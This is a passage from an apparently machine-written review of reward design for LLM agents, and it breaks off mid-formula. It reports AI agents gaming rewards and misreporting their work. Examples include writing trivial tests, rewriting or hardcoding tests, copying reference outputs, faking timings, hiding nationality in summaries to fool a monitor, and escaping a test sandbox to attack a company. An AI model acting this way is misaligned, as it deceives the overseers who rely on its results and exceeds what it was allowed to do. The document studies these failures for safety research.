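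To measure the effect of the command penalties, Wang, Friedland and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without them. They tested it on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The model solved 44.0% before training, 56.0% after training with the penalties and 49.4% after training without them. When trained without the penalties, it repeated commands 66.8% more often than it had before training. It also printed fixed messages and reread files to no purpose, which filled its limited context.

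This is good evidence that an agent can satisfy a coarse reward with fine actions that accomplish nothing. The stage reward covered the right goals, but the judge couldn't reliably distinguish work towards a goal from activity that only looked like it. The gamed reward still had some value, since the model improved by more than five points even without the penalties.

However, it doesn't show what happens when training can change only the coarse decisions. The stage reward is based on a coarse judgment, but training applies it to everything the agent does while carrying out the stage, which is how the agent learned to repeat commands. The plan's tokens get only the outcome reward. This seems a sensible precaution, because the plan determines what each stage must achieve. If stage rewards also shaped the plan, the agent could learn to set itself easy stages.

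The levels limit each other through the way their rewards combine. A stage reward counts for 0.5 when the whole attempt succeeds and 0.2 when it fails. A step that breaks a rule then gets −1, or keeps its existing score if that is lower.

| Whole attempt | Stage | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Achieved | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeds | Not achieved | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | Achieved | −0.8 | −1 |
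| Fails | Not achieved | −1.2 | −1.2 |

An ordinary step in a successful attempt always scores higher than any step in a failed one, so the agent can't do better by completing stages at the expense of the task. As a further precaution, the stage and command rewards apply only when none of a group's attempts succeed or at least 75% do. In other groups, every step gets only the outcome reward.

The formula can still reinforce rule-breaking when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose most attempts also fail a certain stage, so the average score for that stage is close to −1.2. An agent that tricks the judge by repeating a command gets −1 for the repeated steps and −0.8 for the others. Both scores are above average, so training would reinforce even the steps that broke the rule. Even so, the fully trained model showed almost none of the behaviour covered by the rules. The much more severe penalty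 in groups that mostly succeed may be enough to discourage it.

The rules are narrow. For example, they penalize an agent for running the same command three times in a row, or for repeating a command within a stage without changing anything in between. An agent might avoid both penalties by adding a blank line to a file before each test, much as a model evaded the repetition detector in the PURE experiments. The near-absence of penalized behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than the higher success rate on software problems, which doesn't depend on the rules.

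Wang, Friedland and colleagues also had another AI model check 5,912 of the stage rewards, and it labeled 4.84% of them wrong. The most common cause was that the judge assigning the rewards had been given only part of a long record of the agent's work. Training can amplify even this small share of errors.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that each additional shaping reward gives the model something new to exploit. The stage reward, for example, gave agents an incentive to repeat commands, which the outcome reward alone would not have done. Wang, Friedland and colleagues limited this risk at the command level by using only penalties, so agents couldn't earn points there. But dropping the stage reward wasn't clearly better. When they trained on outcomes alone, performance on software problems improved for about 15 steps, then fell back to roughly its starting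 level by step 20.

They also report one hard task on which the agent failed at the first three test points, so the outcome reward was the same each time. Over those tests, it achieved two of eight stages, then four of seven, then five of six. At the last test, it achieved all five stages and solved the task. Stage rewards can therefore measure progress that outcome rewards do not, provided something prevents the agent from faking it.

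### Separate rewards for what to do and how to do it

Designers can also write a separate reward for each level from the start. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to turn written instructions into reward programs for simulated agents. One program rewards the choice of subtask, based on the current state and the previous subtask. The other rewards individual actions, based on the state and the subtask in progress.

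In a rescue task, for example, one instruction set the order of subtasks (deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another) and the other covered how to carry them out (avoid hazards while carrying supplies). Qian and colleagues compared this design with a "flat" reward that depended only on the current state and action. They excluded trained agents that failed the basic task and counted how many of the rest followed the instruction about subtask order as well as possible.

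| Task | Instruction about subtasks | Flat reward | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Finish one type of supply before starting another | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Moving food | Alternate between apples and eggs | 0% | 87.5% |
| Making salad | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Thirty people who watched videos of the rescue and salad agents mostly agreed. On a scale from 1 to 5 for following the subtask instruction, they gave rescue agents with separate rewards an average of 4.76 and those with a flat reward 2.42. Ratings for avoiding hazards were similar under both designs.

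These tests measured how well agents followed instructions, not whether they gamed their rewards, but they show how a reward at the wrong level can create opportunities for gaming. The flat reward had no record of the previous subtask, so GPT-4o sometimes wrote programs that inferred it from other clues. Some used the agent's current location to infer the last item delivered, so an agent could satisfy the reward just by standing in the right place.

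The missing information matters more here than the number of levels, because a flat reward could express the instruction about supplies if the state recorded the last subtask. In the salad task, a flat reward could in principle express the instruction, but only one of GPT-4o's flat programs was correct, because the program had to infer from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping. Describing the choice at the level of subtasks made the reward much easier to write correctly, which leaves fewer errors for the agent to exploit during training.

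## Cheating by strategy: myopic training and recorded cases in coding agents

Agents that repeat empty commands to earn stage rewards exploit how a judge reads their work. An agent can also use an early step to weaken a later check. For example, if it writes the tests for its own program, it can write tests that almost any program would pass. Every test may be correct, and the program may pass them all honestly. The exploit is the combination of the two steps, which makes it a coarse decision.

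### Keeping later success from rewarding an earlier choice

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. An undesired strategy earns a high total reward and requires at least two steps, none of which would earn that reward alone. In single-step hacking, one undesired action is enough, as when a chatbot tells users what they want to hear.

Ordinary reinforcement learning finds multi-step hacks because it gives early actions credit for later rewards. In a task with two steps, it values the first action at

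r₁ + γ·r₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two steps and γ is the discount factor. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, values the same action at

r₁ + approval₁

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, and must make the estimate without seeing what happens next. The reward for the second step trains only that step.

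Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program. The only reward for the tests themselves is an overseer's approval, which is 0.9 for thorough tests and 0.8 for trivial ones. The agent is a poor programmer, so its program earns 0.5 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning values writing thorough tests at 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 and trivial ones at 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, so it teaches the agent to write trivial tests. MONA leaves out the program's reward when it trains the agent to write tests. It compares only 0.9 with 0.8, so it teaches the agent to write thorough tests.

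If the overseer couldn't tell the two kinds of test apart, MONA would give the agent no reason to prefer either. If the overseer mistakenly preferred the trivial tests, perhaps because they looked tidier, MONA would teach the agent to write those. The method still depends on the overseer's judgement, but the overseer only has to be right about one step, not recognise a whole scheme.

Approval works much like a shaping reward, but MONA deliberately gives up a guarantee of potential-based shaping, which preserves whichever policy is best under the outcome reward, even if that policy cheats. Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step a MONA agent has an incentive to influence that step's state and rewards, but none to influence later ones. The agent still has an incentive to make a bad action look promising to the overseer, so MONA doesn't rule out persuasive but unsound plans.

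### Three experiments

In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the tests it passed. Farquhar and colleagues trained the model with ten random seeds for each method. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned high measured reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. Training with MONA led to lower measured reward but better programs.

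Both methods used the same judge and rewards, and training could change the same tokens. They differed only in how far back they assigned credit for a reward, so the experiment isolates the cause of the hacking unusually well. It is less informative about how common such hacking is, because the researchers built an exploit into the task and told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

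The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time, so the model could get more reward by passing the nationality through the rewritten text in a form the monitor missed.

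The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to do this without triggering the monitor. In one example, its summary described a Welsh applicant's debt as low but warned that an otherwise identical English applicant's margin was thin. Its decisions got much worse when the researchers switched the nationalities and kept everything else the same, which shows that it was using nationality. The MONA-trained model scored about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and switching the nationalities made no difference.

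This case is hard to place on a scale from coarse to fine. Passing on the nationality is a strategy, since it increases the reward only through the later decision, but the model carried it out through tone and choice of words. Someone who checked only the plan to summarise the application and then decide would have found nothing wrong.

In the third experiment, an agent in a small grid world had to push one of two boxes into a hole. The task ended when a camera detected a box going in. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then collect the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

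Farquhar and colleagues also tried versions in between, which count the rewards of the next few steps and use approval for everything after that. Counting more steps made cheating more likely, but with noise added to the approval, the agent couldn't finish the task unless they counted more steps. Even with a lot of noise, some settings gave good performance without cheating. But the approval came from a policy that already solved the task honestly, and designers of a harder task wouldn't have such a policy.

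### Why approval can't come from trying the plan out

Farquhar and colleagues tried to improve the overseer's estimate in the loan experiment by having another model finish the task. This model was frozen, so training couldn't change it. It made the loan decision from each summary, and its result served as the approval. The hacking came back because the tone of the summary influenced the frozen model too.

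This matters for planners that are rewarded when other models carry out their plans successfully, as in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*. The reward applies to a coarse decision, but it also reinforces any plan that steers the other models towards an exploit. Better forecasters may not help either. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and so raise the approval for the hack.

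MONA therefore needs an overseer who judges whether an action looks like a sensible way to do the task, rather than whether it will score well. These two judgments differ exactly when the scoring is flawed.

### The price of short-sighted training

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning because it doesn't maximise the total. Some of that lost reward reflects a real loss in performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first mistook this brilliant move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

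Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, ran into a similar problem when they trained a language model to write kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations on graphics processors. The model revised each kernel over several rounds. Short-sighted training, which gave each round credit only for its own kernel and added no approval to compensate, failed to reward early attempts that scored badly but led to fast kernels later.

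Baronio and colleagues settled on adding the later scores, multiplied by 0.4 for each round of delay. A kernel three rounds later counts for about 6% of its score (0.4³). The resulting model, Kevin, solved 82% of test tasks, the same share as a model trained on single rounds. But with failed tasks counted as zero, Kevin's best kernels averaged 1.10 times the speed of the standard versions, compared with 0.85 for the other model. Letting later success reward earlier choices evidently helped here.

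MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, because it only stops the new training from rewarding multi-step schemes. In the programming experiment, the model could still write a program that recognised the expected tests and returned memorised answers. MONA doesn't remove a habit of cheating that the model learned in earlier training, either.

How much MONA prevents therefore depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. A step might be a single command or a whole set of tests, which is a fairly coarse decision. MONA shortens the span over which training can optimise but asks the overseer to think far ahead, so it isn't clearly a case of either coarse or fine rewards. Its experiments show that coarse decisions can contain serious exploits when training rewards them based on final results.

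### Agents that cheated on coding tasks

Coding agents outside MONA's experiments have cheated in similar ways. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or interfering with the task's set-up. METR, which evaluates the abilities of advanced AI models, doesn't think the models misunderstood what users wanted. When asked, they disavowed such strategies.

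*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, an online collection of cases, quotes METR's account of OpenAI's o3 trying to write a faster kernel. The agent immediately decided to return the reference program's output as its own, and in a code comment it called this a "cheating route". It later interfered with the timing as well. In another METR task, OpenAI's o1-preview had to speed up a script that trained a language model. After several failures, it copied an existing model and added random noise to make it look trained.

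The collection also describes a training run at OpenAI in which a model had to repair a code base until its tests passed. The model replaced a missing library with an empty stand-in, then did the same to 19 other files. An agent built by Sakana AI got credit for kernels that did no work, because they reused an answer the reference program had left in memory. Sakana missed this, and outside researchers found it after the release.

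Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on a smaller scale. It legitimately made a script seven times faster, then tried further changes that failed some tests. To pass those tests, it wrote the expected values into the script.

### How Kevin's training rewarded copying

The kernel-writing experiments show why training can teach a model to avoid the work. Baronio and colleagues gave a correct kernel 0.3 points plus its speed relative to the reference program, and gave an incorrect kernel nothing. In early runs, a seven-billion-parameter model often called the reference program instead of writing a kernel. Such a call gives correct results at about the reference speed, so it would earn about 1.3 points.

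The researchers think the model's weakness made this worse. Copying was reinforced most strongly when the model couldn't do the task, because training calculated each attempt's advantage within a group of 16 attempts at the same task. If one attempt copies the reference and the other 15 fail, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9. If seven honest kernels earn the same 1.3 reward as the copy, its advantage drops to 1.

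A larger model, with 32 billion parameters, cheated less blatantly. On some tasks that required combining several operations into one efficient kernel, it combined the simple ones and left the computationally heavy one, which was the one worth improving, in the original library. This was partial work rather than fraud, but the model had still chosen the wrong part of the problem. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any answer that used the library's operations.

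They also tried rewarding intermediate goals, such as a kernel that compiled or ran without errors. The model then concentrated on those goals and produced kernels that compiled but weren't necessarily correct, so the intermediate rewards had created a new way to avoid the task.

### Learning to rewrite the tests

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) studied how this kind of cheating develops during training. They gave two small language models permission to change the tests for programming problems, but never suggested doing so. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

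The models tried rewriting tests from the start but mostly failed, because their new tests still contained real checks that their own programs couldn't pass. After about ten training steps, they turned to solving the problems honestly. They had limited success with medium and hard problems, and after about step 25 they went back to rewriting tests, this time so that the tests checked nothing. The same pattern appeared with five random seeds for each model.

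The models seem to have returned to cheating because honest solutions earned them too little reward. On easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly, but the other still returned to cheating. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. This fits what Baronio and colleagues suspected about their small model, and Wu and Tang's evidence is stronger because they directly varied how much reward came from honest solutions.

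The sequence also shows that whether a strategy earns reward can depend on its details. The models used the same strategy, rewriting the tests, in the first and last phases, but it began to earn reward only once they changed the kind of test they wrote.

Wu and Tang don't present their set-up as typical of real coding systems, and note that it is usually simpler to restrict access to the tests. That would do more to prevent cheating than any change to how finely the judge scored programs. Credit per test, for instance, made little difference in the experiment by Wong and colleagues.

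### Strategy or detail

The table below sorts these cases into strategies, where the exploit replaced or redirected the work as a whole, and details, where it changed one piece of otherwise genuine work.

| Agent | What earned the reward | Scale of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, programming | Easy tests written before the program | Strategy |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, loans | Nationality hidden in the tone of a summary | Strategy carried out through details |
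| o3 | The reference program's answer, then false timings | Strategy |
| o1-preview | A copied model disguised as a trained one | Strategy |
| OpenAI model in training | Empty stand-ins for missing code | Strategy |
| Sakana's kernel agent | An answer left in memory | Strategy |
| Seven-billion-parameter kernel model | A call to the reference program | Strategy |
| 32-billion-parameter kernel model | Work on the easy operations only | Strategy, with some genuine work |
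| Wu and Tang's models | Tests that checked nothing | Strategy |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Expected values written into a faster script | Detail |

Nearly all of these exploits are strategies, so judges' worst mistakes are not necessarily about details. If training could change only a coding agent's plans, and the judge still checked only whether the tests passed, the agent could still earn full marks by rewriting the tests. Training only the details might even be safer in this case, provided the plan already committed the agent to honest work. None of these experiments tested either restriction.

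But the table is weak evidence of how common each kind of exploit is, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed, and a missing program is much easier to notice than a slight bias. One attempt is enough to show that a model replaced 20 files with empty ones, but somebody would have to compare many attempts to discover that training made a model's comments a little more flattering. Even in the loan experiment, the evidence came from switching nationalities across applications, since each summary looked reasonable on its own.

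Wu and Tang's work also suggests that strategic cheating is relatively easy to detect, at least in small models. They compared the model's internal activity on pairs of everyday sentences about taking or not taking shortcuts, and found the direction in which it differed. Their measure along this direction was higher for a cheating attempt than for an honest one in about 97% of comparisons. Similar measures for wordiness, formality and coding style did little better than chance.

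Larger models may be harder to catch. According to the same online collection of cases, Google DeepMind researchers suggested in a follow-up to MONA that models with earlier safety training may avoid writing down certain kinds of reasoning, even when nobody penalises it. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning could then miss a strategy the agent never writes down.

Published collections filter the cases further. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 incidents from METR's own evaluations but omits some of the cheating attempts METR found. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified user reports about misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 45 of them as test tampering and 328 as sycophancy, but these counts depend on what users chose to report.

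The type of judge also affects which exploits appear. For example, an image judge that checks only for objects encourages empty backgrounds. A program that runs tests ignores confident wording and neat formatting, so training with it should do little to reinforce them. It also won't detect that the agent changed the tests unless someone designs it to check. Records of coding agents should therefore contain many strategic exploits and few stylistic ones. Most of these agents learned from final results, so the cases don't show what would happen if a judge scored their plans.

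### How often agents cheat

Measured rates avoid some of this selection because researchers count every attempt, not just the striking ones. In METR's tests of o3 before its release in 2025, between 1% and 2% of attempts included some reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

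OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had 18.6%. 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tracker, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates thus vary widely among current models, and high capability doesn't inevitably lead to cheating.

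Small differences between models mean less because the estimates are imprecise. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. He describes three kinds of cheating in the tests: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. All three kinds of cheating usually involve a choice of approach, but a test designed to detect them can't measure how often the same agents exploit small biases.

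The most serious recent case also involved a change of strategy. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

Estimates also vary with how closely researchers look. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Agents cheated in 37.1% of passes, mostly by finding published solutions or reading answers from the test's own files. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. The different denominators seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its own counts include only what its detection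 tool found.

One remedy is to build opportunities to cheat into the task, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for command-line tasks. This makes counts of cheating more dependable, but only for the exploits the designers planted.

When one strategy is forbidden, agents may switch to another. When Kouremetis added strict warnings, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more under at least one of the warnings.

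Cheating strategies can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

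The effect carried over to new problems, where agents had no teammates' work to copy. They cheated 70% of the time if an accepted cheat had been visible on the earlier problem, and 32% if the earlier record had been empty. A strategy such as passing the visible tests without doing the work can apply to many tasks, so a judge that misses it once may face it again in a different form.

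## Judging plans before they are carried out

The coding agents in these cases mostly earned their rewards from final results. A judge could instead read an agent's plan and reward it before the agent acts, much as MONA's overseer approves each step. This helps only if the judge can tell plans that will work from plans that only sound like they will. Experts did badly at this in the most direct test so far, which used research ideas.

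### What happened to 43 research ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas for language-model research that experts had already scored as written proposals. Some ideas came from human researchers and others from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each participant named the topics they could work on and received a random idea from those topics. Nineteen got a human idea and 24 got an AI idea, without being told which. They could adjust the experiments but not the core method. Each spent about 100 hours on average and wrote a short paper, which four or five reviewers scored without knowing where the idea came from.

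| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure before execution and lower on every measure afterward. The reversal could be chance, because none of the differences after execution was statistically significant when each idea counted once. Counting all 181 reviews separately made three of the four significant, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas' scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, since that difference was significant on all four measures. If the reviewers had been harsher on finished papers than on proposals, both groups'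 scores should have fallen about equally.

Worse execution probably doesn't explain the gap. People who carried out AI ideas spent less time on them (94 hours versus 113), but they knew their topics slightly better. Reviewers also gave the two groups almost identical marks for code quality and for keeping to the original idea.

The experts had therefore overrated the AI ideas' effectiveness by about 1.8 points relative to the human ones. They also had trouble ranking ideas within each group. The correlation between overall scores before and after the ideas were carried out was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few ideas, these estimates could easily be off by 0.2 or more. The final scores are noisy too, so the true relationship may be stronger. Even so, the experts' situation looks a lot like that of the judge in the simple model who scores plans blind.

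The reviewers' comments suggest why. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough", but whether they will be is the main thing one would want to know about a plan. After the work was done, reviewers complained about weak comparisons, high computing costs and methods that barely beat a simple prompt. A careful reader could have caught some of the faults earlier, such as an AI idea's reliance on a dataset that didn't exist. Six AI ideas called for people to evaluate the results, a feature one reviewer had praised in a proposal, but the researchers couldn't afford this and used automatic scoring instead. Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the main result.

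Nobody had trained the AI system on these reviewers' scores, so the errors arose without any optimization pressure from them. Training on such scores would presumably reinforce whatever made the AI ideas look better than they were, though the study doesn't show how much damage that would do. All the ideas concerned prompting methods, and newer models' ideas may hold up better. The reviewers' difficulty is less likely to have changed, since they would still be judging ideas without the results.

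### Training a model to write research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on scores for plans. To make the scoring rubrics, they had a language model write down the researchers' goal for each of 6,872 published machine-learning papers and list what a good plan would need. A second model cut each list to ten criteria.

The judge was a frozen copy of the model being trained, Qwen3-30B. It saw the rubric and a reference solution, while the planner saw only the goal. For each criterion, the judge checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines on problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and wasted effort. A criterion counted as met only if the judge found no violation. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan broke the required format or ran over 750 words, a limit that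 keeps the planner from padding.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The trained model did best on meeting the stated requirements, where it won 77% of comparisons. It won only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility.

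Training showed clear signs of over-optimization. The frozen judge's score kept rising throughout, but after about step 120 it began to diverge from the score of a stronger held-out judge, Claude 4 Sonnet. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have led the frozen judge to score them too highly. They used the model from step 100 for their main results.

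Even with early stopping, the frozen judge rated the plans as increasingly economical as training went on, while Claude rated them as less economical. The human experts seem to have agreed with Claude, since they gave the plans low marks for feasibility. This looks like mild gaming in a model that was otherwise better.

A research plan is a coarse decision, but a 750-word plan has plenty of room for impressive details. If a judge has a weakness for such details, rewarding plans can still train a model to exploit it by putting them in the plan.

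Nobody carried out any of these plans. When asked which plan would lead to better results, the experts chose the trained model's plan 73% of the time, but the reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues made this kind of forecast poorly. Comparing two plans for the same goal may be easier than scoring unrelated ideas, so the experts' preference deserves some weight. It is good evidence that the plans became more useful to read, but weak evidence that they would work. The evidence is weaker still for medicine, where only language models scored the plans. On the machine-learning goals, a panel of such models agreed only modestly with the experts about which plan was better.

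### Searching for plans that fool the judge

Some AI alignment researchers expect this kind of problem to get much worse as planners become more capable. They consider an agent whose goal is to find plans that a judge rates highly. Working plans serve this goal only because they tend to get good ratings, so a useless plan that the judge badly overrates serves it just as well. The researchers argue that the more thoroughly the agent searches, the more likely it is to end up with a plan the judge is badly wrong about.

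Having more possible plans makes this worse. If an agent makes one choice among ten actions, its designers can check the judge's rating of all ten. If it makes such a choice at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 possible plans. With normally distributed errors, the earlier bound on the largest error rises from about 2σ to 21σ. The errors could be much larger than that if plans are written in ordinary language, because a plan can then contain arguments that may persuade the judge to overrate it.

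This counts against the idea that coarse decisions are safer to reward. A report may have fewer sensible outlines than possible wordings, but an agent can choose from far more long plans than next actions. By this argument, it is fairly safe to approve one action from a short list but unsafe to approve three paragraphs of free text.

The researchers who make this argument prefer an agent that cares about the outcome itself. It would still estimate how well its plans would work, and it could still be wrong. But it would regard plans that fooled its estimates as mistakes, while the first agent would look for them. Training on scores could in principle produce either kind of agent, so the argument isn't an objection to using scores in training.

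Critics reply that a capable judge can mark down a plan that seems likely to trick it. It could also examine the reasoning behind a plan, and reject plans that would make the agent much more capable without improving the judge. They add that training the agent to care about the outcome has a similar problem, because mistakes in that training can give it the wrong goal. For example, an agent rewarded for a convincing photograph of a finished bridge may learn to care about photographs rather than bridges.

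The two sides assume different things about search. The original argument is strongest if the agent can search almost all possible plans, because one serious flaw in the judge is then enough for the agent to game it. The reply depends on the judge keeping up with the agent, which is more plausible if the search is limited or the judge improves as the agent does. Having the planner propose only one or two plans at a time doesn't help much, because training may already have selected strongly for the kind of plan it proposes.

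Today's evidence comes from much weaker search. The plans from the planner trained by Goel and colleagues improved at first, and then it learned to add superfluous details, which is far from finding an argument that no judge could resist. Their judge had to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it, a simple version of what the critics suggest. This made the judge stricter and brought its scores closer to those of stronger models, but the planner still learned to exploit it eventually. Because the judge stayed frozen during training, the experiment didn't test a judge that improves alongside the planner.

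A judge that watches for tricks would also have helped little with the 43 research ideas, because the reviewers' main problem was that they didn't know how the experiments would turn out.

### When agents don't follow their plans

Approving a plan also achieves little if the agent then does something else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often this happens. They had a language model choose a type of plan, write a plan of that type, and then act one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows how often the agents passed.

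| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks in a simulation (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22% to 45% for the first three sets of tasks, but this excludes Gemma's 12.1%. Agents followed longer plans less often, which is partly inevitable because a longer plan has more steps to miss. On the household tasks, they followed between 37% and 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

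The exact percentages are uncertain because the program agreed only weakly with two human annotators. On a sample of 100 runs, its agreement scores were 0.31 and 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The annotators agreed with each other about as weakly (0.35), so it is evidently hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan.

Departing from a plan can be sensible when the agent learns something new. But if agents often depart from their plans, rewarding good plans may mostly teach them to write good plans, with much less effect on what they do. A judge could approve a careful, honest plan, and the agent could then act quite differently without intending to deceive anyone.

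Another language model scored the quality of plans for the household tasks from 0 to 3, and Oota and colleagues also compared these scores with the agents' success. In all but the first row of this table, the software made the agent act according to the type of plan it had.

| How the agent used plans | DeepSeek-V4, plan score | DeepSeek-V4, success | Qwen3.6, plan score | Qwen3.6, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
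| Wrote a plan, then acted freely | 2.84 | 48% | 2.76 | 54% |
| Followed a fixed plan | 2.75 | 55% | 2.44 | 56% |
| Revised the plan after each step | 2.84 | 64% | 2.66 | 68% |
| Divided the task into subgoals for separate workers | 2.72 | 85% | 2.82 | 74% |
| Carried out several plans and kept the best attempt | 2.53 | 91% | 1.94 | 79% |

For both models, the method with the lowest-scoring plans had the highest success rate. This is a slightly unfair test of the judge, because that method doesn't depend on any single plan being good. But within each method, plan scores also barely predicted which tasks an agent would complete, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. Most of the average scores were close to the maximum of 3, which left little room for a strong correlation, and a more capable judge might have spread them out better. Still, these scores would have given a planner almost no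 useful guidance as a reward.

### Judging a plan by its results

The last method in the table judges plans by their results. The agent carries out about three plans separately, and a judge then chooses among the records of what happened. Part of the method's success comes from having more attempts, so Oota and colleagues also gave an agent without plans three attempts and used the same judge to choose the best. Trying several plans still did better, by 12 to 38 percentage points on the household tasks.

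Carrying out several plans wasn't always the best use of extra attempts. DeepSeek-V4 reached 96% on these tasks with subgoals and three retries, compared with 92% when it carried out several plans. Gemma 4 succeeded 50% of the time when it carried out several plans, compared with 60% when it made a single attempt with subgoals.

An agent's success can also be a poor reason to reward a plan, because the agent may have ignored the plan or rescued a bad one through skilled execution. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) faced the second problem in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, where they trained a language model to turn planning tasks into formal problems. The model writes down the starting situation, the possible actions and the goal, and a program called a solver looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the solver fails, the model uses the error messages to repair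 what it wrote. Once the model is good at repairs, final success no longer distinguishes a good first draft from a poor one. The researchers therefore base the first draft's reward partly on whether the solver succeeds before any repairs, and not on the final result.

The model can game the solver's success because the model writes the goal. If the task is to move five crates to a warehouse and the model writes a goal that mentions only one, the solver will find a plan more easily and report success. After training, the system solved 70.8% of the test tasks by the solver's standard, but only 66.3% faithfully to the original request. About 6.4% of its successes therefore solved a different problem from the one requested.

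The system also learns to predict the solver's verdict, and it uses this prediction as part of the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that, on average, the prediction differs from the true correctness of the output by at most

ε + δ

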